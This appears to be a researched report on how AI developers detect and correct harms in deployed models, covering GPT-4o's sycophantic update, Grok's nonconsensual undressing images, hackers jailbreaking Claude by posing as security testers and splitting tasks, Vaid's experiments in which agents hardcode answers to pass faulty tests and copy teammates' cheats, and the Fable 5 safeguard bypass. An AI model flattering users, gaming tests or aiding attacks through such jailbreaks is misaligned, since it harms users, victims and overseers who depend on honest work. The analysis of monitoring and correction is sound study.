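The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday its staff could see a problem. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. This required no retraining, so it could quickly reduce the harm while they prepared a rollback. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

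OpenAI therefore detected the problem about three days after the first users were exposed to it. Changing the system prompt then took less than a day, and the full rollback took about two days. This was fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The three-day figure also excludes the testers' warnings before launch.

OpenAI published no measurement of how well the correction worked. The rollback could remove only the sycophancy that the update had added. The earlier version presumably had some too, since staff were already discussing the risk.

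OpenAI then changed its launch process. It promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. The promises are sensible, but OpenAI still decides whether it has kept them.

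### Every update is another release

OpenAI had expected the April update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. The company reserved its tests for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, for models that might be at the frontier, and published system cards only for big launches, so the retuned GPT-4o qualified for neither. But almost nobody outside OpenAI had used this version, and it went from a small test group to all of ChatGPT in two days. A release gate that applied only to models with new names would have missed it. OpenAI reached much the same conclusion, writing that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

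Extending the gate to every change would also delay corrections. If OpenAI had needed outside approval for each new system prompt, it could hardly have acted on a Sunday night. A workable rule would probably let a developer restrict a model or return to an approved version immediately, but require tests before changes that might add risk. Britain's Online Safety Act has a roughly similar rule for online platforms. According to Ofcom (2026), which enforces the act, a platform must update its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service.

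API customers can avoid silent changes to a model by choosing a dated version. The name gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for example, refers to one fixed version for as long as OpenAI offers it. The plain name gpt-4o refers to whichever version OpenAI currently assigns to it, and chatgpt-4o-latest followed the version in ChatGPT. A company that uses one of these general names gets improvements automatically, but it also gets any new faults, and its earlier tests may no longer apply.

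People using the ChatGPT app did not have that choice. In a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user asked for a log of changes and the option to defer or decline an update.

That option would make correction harder. When a developer retrains a model to fix a fault, customers on an older dated version still get the fault until they switch or the developer retires their version. A classifier can also cover old versions, but it doesn't change the model itself. If ChatGPT's users had been able to decline updates in April, some would have avoided the flattering version, but others who enjoyed it might have declined the rollback.

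### Withdrawing a model that people rely on

In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had grown attached to the model, which had a reputation for trying to please. OpenAI (2026) said that subscribers wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. In April 2025, the company had rolled back a version of GPT-4o that exaggerated this manner.

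The April rollback caused little disruption because it removed a version that was only days old and restored one that people knew. In August, OpenAI removed a model that had been in ChatGPT for fifteen months. O'Brien and colleagues had worried mainly about businesses that build products on a model. Those businesses can at least arrange a substitute in advance, but someone who relies on a chatbot's personality may not regard any other model as a substitute.

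OpenAI was more careful in its second attempt to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It worked on the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and waited while most people moved to the newer models. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. By then, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. OpenAI did not say exactly which users it was counting, but 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users of April 2025 would be 500,000 people.

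Three days before the deadline, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were making their own replacements. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it available through the API, as its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms.

OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o to concentrate on the models that most people use, and did not present the retirement as a safety measure. A six-month delay did little harm to that goal. If GPT-4o had been dangerous, six months would have been far too long, and an urgent withdrawal would have led to the same protests. Developers have mixed motives for preventing users from becoming this dependent on a model, because people keep paying for a product they find hard to give up.

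### Grok's image editor

The Grok feature that caused the harm was new, so few people could have depended on it. Grok is built into the social network X, which xAI owned at the time. Users can tag the chatbot under someone else's post and get a public reply, so an altered photograph can appear directly below the original.

The first warning came on 6 May 2025, months before the main episode. In *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*, Maiberg (2025) reported for the news site 404 Media that Grok would publicly fulfil users' requests to undress women in photographs, typically by posting a version with the woman in underwear or a bikini. After the report, Grok began refusing such requests, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*.

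On 24 December X introduced a feature that let users edit other people's images and videos without their permission. Harrison Dupré (2026) found in *Live Coverage* that requests to undress women and girls rose sharply between 28 and 31 December. On the 31st Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

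Conger and colleagues at The New York Times used two AI models to examine 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 that 65% of the images, or about three million, were sexualised. Its count included men and children and treated ordinary swimwear as revealing, which may account for much of the difference. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and from these estimated a total of more than 23,000.

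The table follows the response through early February, mainly from Harrison Dupré's timeline, Ofcom's announcements and Conger and colleagues' report.

| Date in 2026 | X and xAI | Governments and regulators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | An xAI employee tells a user that the team is looking into tighter safeguards | – |
| 2 January | Musk responds to the issue with a laughing emoji | India demands a report within 72 hours; French prosecutors promise an investigation |
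| 3 January | X threatens to suspend users who make illegal images | Malaysia announces an investigation |
| 5 January | – | Ofcom gives X until 9 January to explain itself |
| 8–9 January | X limits Grok's image tools to paying users | – |
| 11–12 January | – | Malaysia and Indonesia impose bans; Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X stops all users from having Grok's account edit real people into revealing clothing | California's attorney general has by now opened an investigation |
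| 26 January | – | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 3 February | – | Britain's data protection regulator opens an investigation |

An apology also circulated on 2 January, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) points out that Grok had generated it at a user's request. The employee's reply of 1 January, which Gold quotes in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, is better evidence that somebody at xAI knew.

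If the harm began with the new feature on 24 December, detection time was at most eight days. Correction time, counted from the employee's reply, was seven days for the first restriction and thirteen for the block on X. The Times estimated that Grok posted an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day during this period. At that rate, Grok posted about 1.4 million of them between the employee's reply and the first restriction.

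Conger and colleagues report that limiting the tool to paying users significantly reduced the number of images, but they give no figure. After the block of 14 January, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women into leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Neither measure covered Grok's separate app and website. On 3 February Reuters published a test in which nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves or colleagues. Gairola (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* that Grok still produced sexualised versions in private, even after the reporters told it the person had not consented.

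Nobody outside the company can say how much the restrictions reduced the total harm. Researchers could count the images on X because Grok posted them publicly, but they had no public record of images from the app and the website.

### Could xAI have acted sooner?

Some of xAI's difficulty was technical. Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer and policy researcher at Stanford University, told PBS that effective safeguards are very hard to build because users find such inventive ways around them. The leotards are a small example of her point, since a rule against bikinis does not cover everything people might want to misuse. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can scan an image for children and make the model more cautious, but that this slows answers, takes more computing and causes the model to refuse some harmless requests. Musk appeared to blame "adversarial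 hacking", according to Newswav.

This explains why the restrictions failed to block everything, but not why X waited until 8 January to introduce the first one. X did not need a good filter to turn off a two-week-old editing feature. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 January that Erika Hilton, a Brazilian lawmaker, had called for X to disable its AI functions until an investigation was complete. Limiting the tool to subscribers did not require judging individual pictures either, so X could presumably have done it a week earlier.

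Most of the misuse did not require ingenuity. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 requests made to Grok between 25 December and 1 January, and Gold reports that words such as "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" were common. A filter for plain requests could have stopped many of them, although users would soon have found ways around it. xAI had already made Grok refuse "remove her clothes" in May. The Reuters reporters used no tricks when they told Grok that the subjects did not consent.

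People inside the companies also described reluctance to restrict Grok. One source told Gold that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and had complained about restrictions on Grok's image generator at a meeting a few weeks before the crisis. Three members of xAI's safety staff announced their departures around the same time. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that the company embraced sexual material to attract users and ignored internal warnings. Much of this comes from anonymous sources, and xAI answered Gold only with an automated message attacking the press, but the accounts are consistent with what the company did in public.

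The Independent relayed a report that xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. A team that small may have been unable to build better filters in a week. But the company chose the team's size, and it did not need a larger one to switch off the editor. The delay before the first restriction therefore seems to have come mainly from unwillingness, and the failures afterwards from both unwillingness and a lack of staff.

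Outside pressure probably helped. X limited the tool to subscribers just before Ofcom's deadline and introduced the wider block two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, though the bans and public outcry were also pushing X to restrict the tool. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that X also made immediate changes when the regulator raised its finding that some accounts could see pornography without proving the user's age.

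Ofcom had less power over Grok outside X. It explained in February that the Online Safety Act mostly covers material that users share with one another or find through a search, so it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. It could still consider whether the service needed age checks for pornography. X's restrictions in January covered Grok on X but not the standalone service, where Ofcom's powers were weakest. The data protection regulator's investigation covers both X and xAI.

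Formal decisions have taken much longer than the restrictions did. In October 2026, nine months after opening its case, Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. It had still not issued a provisional finding. The European Commission had not finished its investigation by early December (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*).

The EU requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, which might have caught the problem beforehand. But Vergnolle also found that X had filed three annual reports without assessing Grok, one of which rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. A duty to assess changes before they go live is of little use if the company can leave the changed product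 out of the assessment.

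## Finding misuse across accounts: an espionage campaign and influence operations

Spies and propagandists hide what they do with a model, unlike the people who used Grok in public, and they can split the work into requests that each look harmless. The company that serves the model receives all of those requests and may be the only one able to connect them. Anthropic connected such requests in September 2025, after hackers used its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. OpenAI did the same in 2026 with Russian and Iranian propagandists using ChatGPT.

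### Thirty targets and ten days

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

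Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing an attack on it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Several copies of Claude worked at once, and at peak they made several requests a second, far more than people could have typed.

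Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work. The hackers told it that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences, and they split the attack into small technical tasks. Companies do pay for such tests, which involve much the same technical steps as an attack but have the target's consent. Claude could not tell from a request to scan a server whether the target had consented. Testing before release would not have solved this problem either, because it can measure how well a model finds flaws, but an honest security tester needs the same ability.

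Claude's output was also unreliable. It overstated findings, included passwords that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check it.

Anthropic eventually detected the attackers because of their sustained activity. Over the next ten days, its investigators used Claude to help analyse the records and determine the extent of the campaign. They banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and shared their findings with the authorities. Anthropic then improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

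Anthropic did not say when the campaign began. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues hacking groups and their methods, dates it to September 2025. If that is right, Anthropic detected it within about two weeks. That is quick for espionage but slow compared with the attack itself, in which Claude took two to six hours to go through a victim's database, copy it and sort the contents by value. Because the investigation took ten days, some accounts that Anthropic had not yet found may have stayed active for part of that time.

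Anthropic found evidence that the hackers had given other teams their access to victims' networks, and those teams could continue without Claude. The warnings to victims may therefore have done more good than the bans, because an organisation that knows about a break-in can shut out the intruders whatever software they use. The warnings don't restrict the model, so they fall outside the five groups of corrections O'Brien and colleagues describe. But Anthropic could warn the victims only because the hackers' requests had passed through its computers.

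### From a flagged message to a banned network

Providers don't publish all the details of how they monitor use, since attackers would read them too. Monitoring generally starts with software called a classifier, which checks single exchanges for signs of forbidden work, such as malicious code, and either blocks the exchange or flags it. A flag on its own is weak evidence, because students, security staff and novelists all ask about break-ins.

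The provider then looks for links between flagged accounts, such as a shared payment card or network address, similar instructions, or an interest in the same target. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes using metadata (information about an account's activity other than the text of its conversations) to find accounts that belong to the same resale network. Anthropic tries to trace these accounts to a single organisation and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one at a time.

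Next, investigators read the conversations and compare them with evidence from elsewhere. They may find that a suspicious group of accounts belongs to a university course. If they find an attacker, the provider can ban the whole group, warn victims and tell other companies what to look for. It can also use the findings to improve the classifiers so that they flag the next attacker sooner.

Anthropic used this mixture of automatic safeguards and human investigation to find 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded from these accounts that the most dangerous users now stand out by their orchestration, meaning how they organise AI systems into a larger operation, and no longer by their technical skill. A classifier that checks one message at a time would have trouble detecting orchestration.

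Attackers are rare, so most flags will be false, as they would have been with OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. Investigators can eliminate most of these false alarms by checking flagged accounts for suspicious links to other accounts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers, and that its classifier flags 90 of the attackers and 9,999 (1%) of the honest users. If 80% of attackers and 1% of honest users have such links, investigators who open only the flagged accounts with links would examine 72 attackers and about 100 honest users, few enough for people to read the conversations.

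However, 28 attackers now escape instead of 10. The calculation also assumes that the two signs are unrelated among honest users, which often won't be true. For example, the staff of a security firm may well share a network address and all ask about break-ins.

Monitoring of this kind lets a provider govern conduct that depends on the users rather than the model. Before release, a developer can test how Claude answers a request to scan a server, but not whether forty accounts opened later will all belong to one intelligence agency.

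### Fake journalists and a think tank

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The operators of both had hidden their location with VPNs, services that route a user's traffic through another country. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia.

The Russian group ran a fake research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), it presented itself as a centre for studying the Indian diaspora in the region. Local recruits, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, produced most of its original material. The operators mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents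 and scripts for audio recordings, and at least some of their claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators of one hoax said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine. These featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish report about the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

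OpenAI knew about much of this because the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors. It found that the operators had taken credit in these reports for some events they had not caused. Still, the reports let OpenAI's investigators see work that people had done in schools and offices without a chatbot, though providers cannot count on operators to disclose such work. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators' attempt to save themselves work had helped get them caught.

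The Iranian group invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) dates the earliest to July 2025 and the latest to October 2026. The operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start. They also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. The articles probably reached more people, since one of the outlets had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook.

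The bans themselves probably did little to the Russian campaign, since the Russians could go back to writing their own progress reports. OpenAI wrote that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The Iranians had more to lose, because Linvill thinks that a few years ago such a group would have struggled much more to write articles that legitimate outlets would accept. But they could now use many other models to write a convincing article in English.

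Exposing the operation may have had more effect than banning its accounts. OpenAI could close accounts on its own service, but it had no power over the sites that had published the operation's articles. After editors learned which contributors were fake, Middle East Monitor, a British site that had published at least 21 articles by four of them, took down their author pages. The posts on Daily Kos, an American site where anyone can join the community section and publish without review, were still up when NPR reported on the case.

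OpenAI will presumably recognise this kind of front sooner next time. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had already reported in August the banning of a cluster of Russian accounts that promoted another supposed group of experts, the International Burke Institute in Israel.

### Controlling groups of agents

A single operator can now direct many agents at once. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes Chinese-speaking hackers whose lead agent divided its work among many others running in parallel. The hackers also had thirteen agents that collected material from websites on a schedule, even when the hackers were away. The group targeted about fifty organisations before Anthropic banned its accounts.

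O'Brien and colleagues described a similar hypothetical case in 2023, in which a company raises its hourly limit on prompts. Political operatives take advantage of the change, and so does a worldwide network of agents that begins stealing trade secrets about American computer chips. Nobody knows who is directing the network. Under the old limit, such agents ran out of prompts several minutes into each hour and had to stop. By restoring that limit, the company slows all of them at once, without first having to work out which ones are hostile or who owns them.

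That makes a request limit useful in an emergency, but it also lowers the limit for every honest customer who isn't on the list of exceptions. A limit per account also does little against an operator with many accounts. If each account may send 100 prompts an hour, an operator who needs 10,000 can use a hundred accounts. The company would have to link those accounts before it could limit their combined use.

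Harm can also spread among agents without any hostile operator. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheat on a task to pass an automatic check. In 17 experiments, agents worked on programming problems for a total of 20,111 rounds, counting each agent's rounds separately. In the main design, one of the tests supplied with each problem was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The agents had instructions not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by writing code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer.

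Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. Other agents worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That gap probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the teams had filled their files themselves and a problem that tempted one agent would also tempt its teammates. In a later experiment, Vaid changed only the number of accepted cheats in the file, and the effect was still very large. The same model cheated 44% of the time with none and 96% with one. Two other OpenAI models went from 9% to 86% and from 17% to 58%.

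Catching a cheat did not stop others from copying it. Vaid had an AI reviewer check the code, and the reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the code still cheated. Adding a line to the file stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest agent in the team's chat reduced cheating more, but its effect depended on timing. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

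Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the latest code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. No agent cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

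The first 14 experiments, including the networks, used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. These results don't settle which company's models resist cheating better, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

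The experiments show that a model that behaves well alone may behave badly in a group, even with the same weights and the same rule against cheating. Vaid produced this behaviour in a laboratory, and a developer could check for it before release by running the same experiments, as Vaid recommends. But the developer can't test in advance every combination of agents, shared files and automatic checks that customers will later put together.

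Vaid did not test whether a provider could notice such spread among its customers' agents. An agent that reads a teammate's code normally sends it to the provider as part of its next request, so the evidence would pass through the provider's computers, but recognising it would be harder. Vaid knew which test was wrong, yet about a fifth of the submissions that the first version of the automatic detector flagged were not cheats. A later version was almost always right. A provider looking at a customer's software project would usually not know which tests were faulty or what rules the customer had set.

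The customer knows both and is better placed to act. Vaid suggests that a system should accept code only after it has passed hidden tests, and that honest agents should be able to have an acceptance reversed. The provider could probably help most by retraining the model to report faulty tests, as Claude Opus 5.5 did, which would help every customer who uses the new version. A request limit would slow honest agents as much as cheating ones. Companies can also monitor their internal agents, whose tasks and rules they know.

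### Where the provider's view ends

In its report on the espionage campaign, Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only what the hackers did with Claude. Many operators use more than one company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian group that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video generators. Anthropic found a network of fraudulent dating apps that used Claude for conversations with victims and other companies' models for the rest of the work. Anthropic shared its findings with those companies. Without such exchanges, each provider would see only part of the operation, and operators banned by one provider could still use the others' models.

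The same difficulty arises when a customer combines agents built on different companies' models. Vaid also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two small open-weight models, and they too cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Cheating could therefore presumably spread from one company's model to another's through a shared file. Each provider would see its own agents' requests, and only the customer would have the full record. If some of the agents ran on the customer's own machines, no provider would see their requests.

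Attackers can also use a model through somebody else's account by stealing an API key, the secret code that software uses to prove it is allowed access. Criminals now buy and sell these keys. As Anthropic points out, a stolen key gives an attacker free computing and makes the attacker's activity look like the customer's. One criminal group used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. When a provider blocks a stolen key, the customer's own product may stop working.

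Some customers reach a model through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company has the customer's name and payment details and, depending on the contract, may also hold the records of use. An attacker with one account at the developer and another at a cloud company might look like two unrelated customers. Unauthorised resellers make users even harder to identify, since they send many people's requests through accounts opened under false names. Banning those accounts may not stop the traffic for long. When Anthropic closed one set that the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude's answers, the traffic quickly moved to another set.

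Investigators also need records. Some businesses have contracts under which a provider does not keep their prompts after answering them. A classifier can still check each exchange as it happens, but nobody can later connect a request from March with one from June. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 for 30 days, which would cover an investigation as long as the one in 2025 but, unless something raised suspicion early, only a small part of a campaign as long as the Iranian one.

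Longer retention would let providers catch more attackers but would reduce everyone else's privacy. The report of September 2026 shows some of what a provider can learn about its users. Anthropic identified two of the Chinese-speaking hackers as undergraduates, named the subject they were studying, and knew that one had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job at another. Anthropic had to examine the accounts before it could be sure who was a hacker, so it could learn similar things about an honest student whose questions were flagged.

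Identity checks would make stolen or invented names less useful. Anthropic can already require them when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. The checks also require honest users to give Anthropic more personal information. Determined criminals may still get through, since one group in Anthropic's report had used automation to get past identity checks at other online businesses.

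## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. One of them, Claude Fable 5, had been on general sale for three days. It returned on 1 July with a new filter, and over the following months Anthropic loosened several of the model's original restrictions.

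### One model, two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public, so its safeguards had to restrict the hacking abilities that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from general release in April. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on this problem.

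Anthropic had trained the model to decline dangerous requests. It also added classifiers to detect attempts at distillation and requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered in Fable's place and the user saw a notice. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, argued that a user can exploit a large model's ability to think about a request to trick it, while a separate classifier is much simpler and should be harder to fool.

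Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Suppose requests are ordered from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, and the classifier blocks everything past a certain point. It will make mistakes near that point, but if the point lies well inside the harmless range, most of the requests it lets through by mistake will be harmless too. The drawback is that Fable turns down some reasonable questions from honest users. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and in biology it blocked almost everything.

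Another safeguard worked after the model had answered. Anthropic required all traffic to the two models to be kept for 30 days, including traffic through the cloud companies that resell them. Investigators can use these records to find attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

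Anthropic did not expect its safeguards to stop everyone. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a specific behaviour, while a universal one lets the user work almost as if there were no safeguards. Before launch, outside testers in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Another tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests, and Fable complied with none of the requests. Anthropic still thought universal jailbreaks were probably impossible to rule out. It aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale, so the decision to release Fable 5 assumed that Anthropic would keep correcting it.

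### Limits that users could not see

The first correction came within two days and concerned a hidden safeguard. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the description of this safeguard from the 319-page system card. When a user asked for help developing frontier language models, such as help with training systems, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful. It could alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or apply a small amount of extra training. Anthropic would not notify the user or switch the request to another model. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

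Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it did not want to help the customers most willing to break those terms.

Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "appalling". Jeremy Howard of fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Anthropic apologised on 10 June and agreed to make the limits visible. Its *System Card* (2026) records the change in a revision dated 11 June. Flagged requests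 would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as with requests about cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the limits, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. By Anthropic's account, hiding the limits allowed it to make them narrower, so it could release the model sooner and block few harmless requests by mistake.

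Showing every block helps attackers adjust their prompts and try again, but it also lets honest researchers know they have been blocked, so they can ask someone else or complain. If Anthropic had flagged a researcher by mistake under the hidden policy, the researcher would have received a poor answer and might have relied on it.

Outsiders would have had little chance of finding these limits, because they affected three requests in ten thousand and a deliberately weakened answer looks much like an ordinary bad one. Critics could object only because Anthropic had described the policy in its document. A developer that can improve a live model without asking its customers can also make it worse for some of them. The restriction also served Anthropic's commercial interests, and it stayed in place after Anthropic made it visible.

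### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a way its researchers had found to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells the company's models through its own cloud service. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times, according to a source close to the company, and the government had not objected.

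Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 pm Eastern time, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, without saying what the threat was. The Commerce Department's formal letter arrived at 5:21 pm. By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable 5.

The shutdown came about a day after Amazon's first call and less than five hours after the letter. X had taken a week to place its first restriction on Grok after an employee acknowledged the problem.

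The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, including people abroad, many foreign residents of the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff. The order took effect at once and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so the company shut the models down for everyone, though the letter had not required this. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

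### How serious was the bypass?

The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic concluded that the technique reached only into the safety margin and gave access to routine defensive work.

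Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside specialists agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Stamos organised an open letter in which nearly 150 security leaders asked the government to lift the controls. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he distinguished finding individual flaws from turning them into complete attacks without human help, which is what Mythos does best. Amazon did not claim to have got Fable to produce complete attacks in this way.

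David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave a different account. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports Sacks's claim that Amodei refused and that the administration imposed the controls reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

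These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amodei argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow, and Anthropic left the model up on Friday afternoon, which officials could reasonably take as a refusal. By the time Anthropic announced the shutdown, it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, but it said that nobody had given it written details of the national security concern. The two sides disagreed mainly about what a breach of this kind proved. If Fable's filters had one hole, the government could fear that there were others that gave access to the full abilities of Mythos. Officials told Axios that they were not worried about other models because none exceeded the level Mythos had set.

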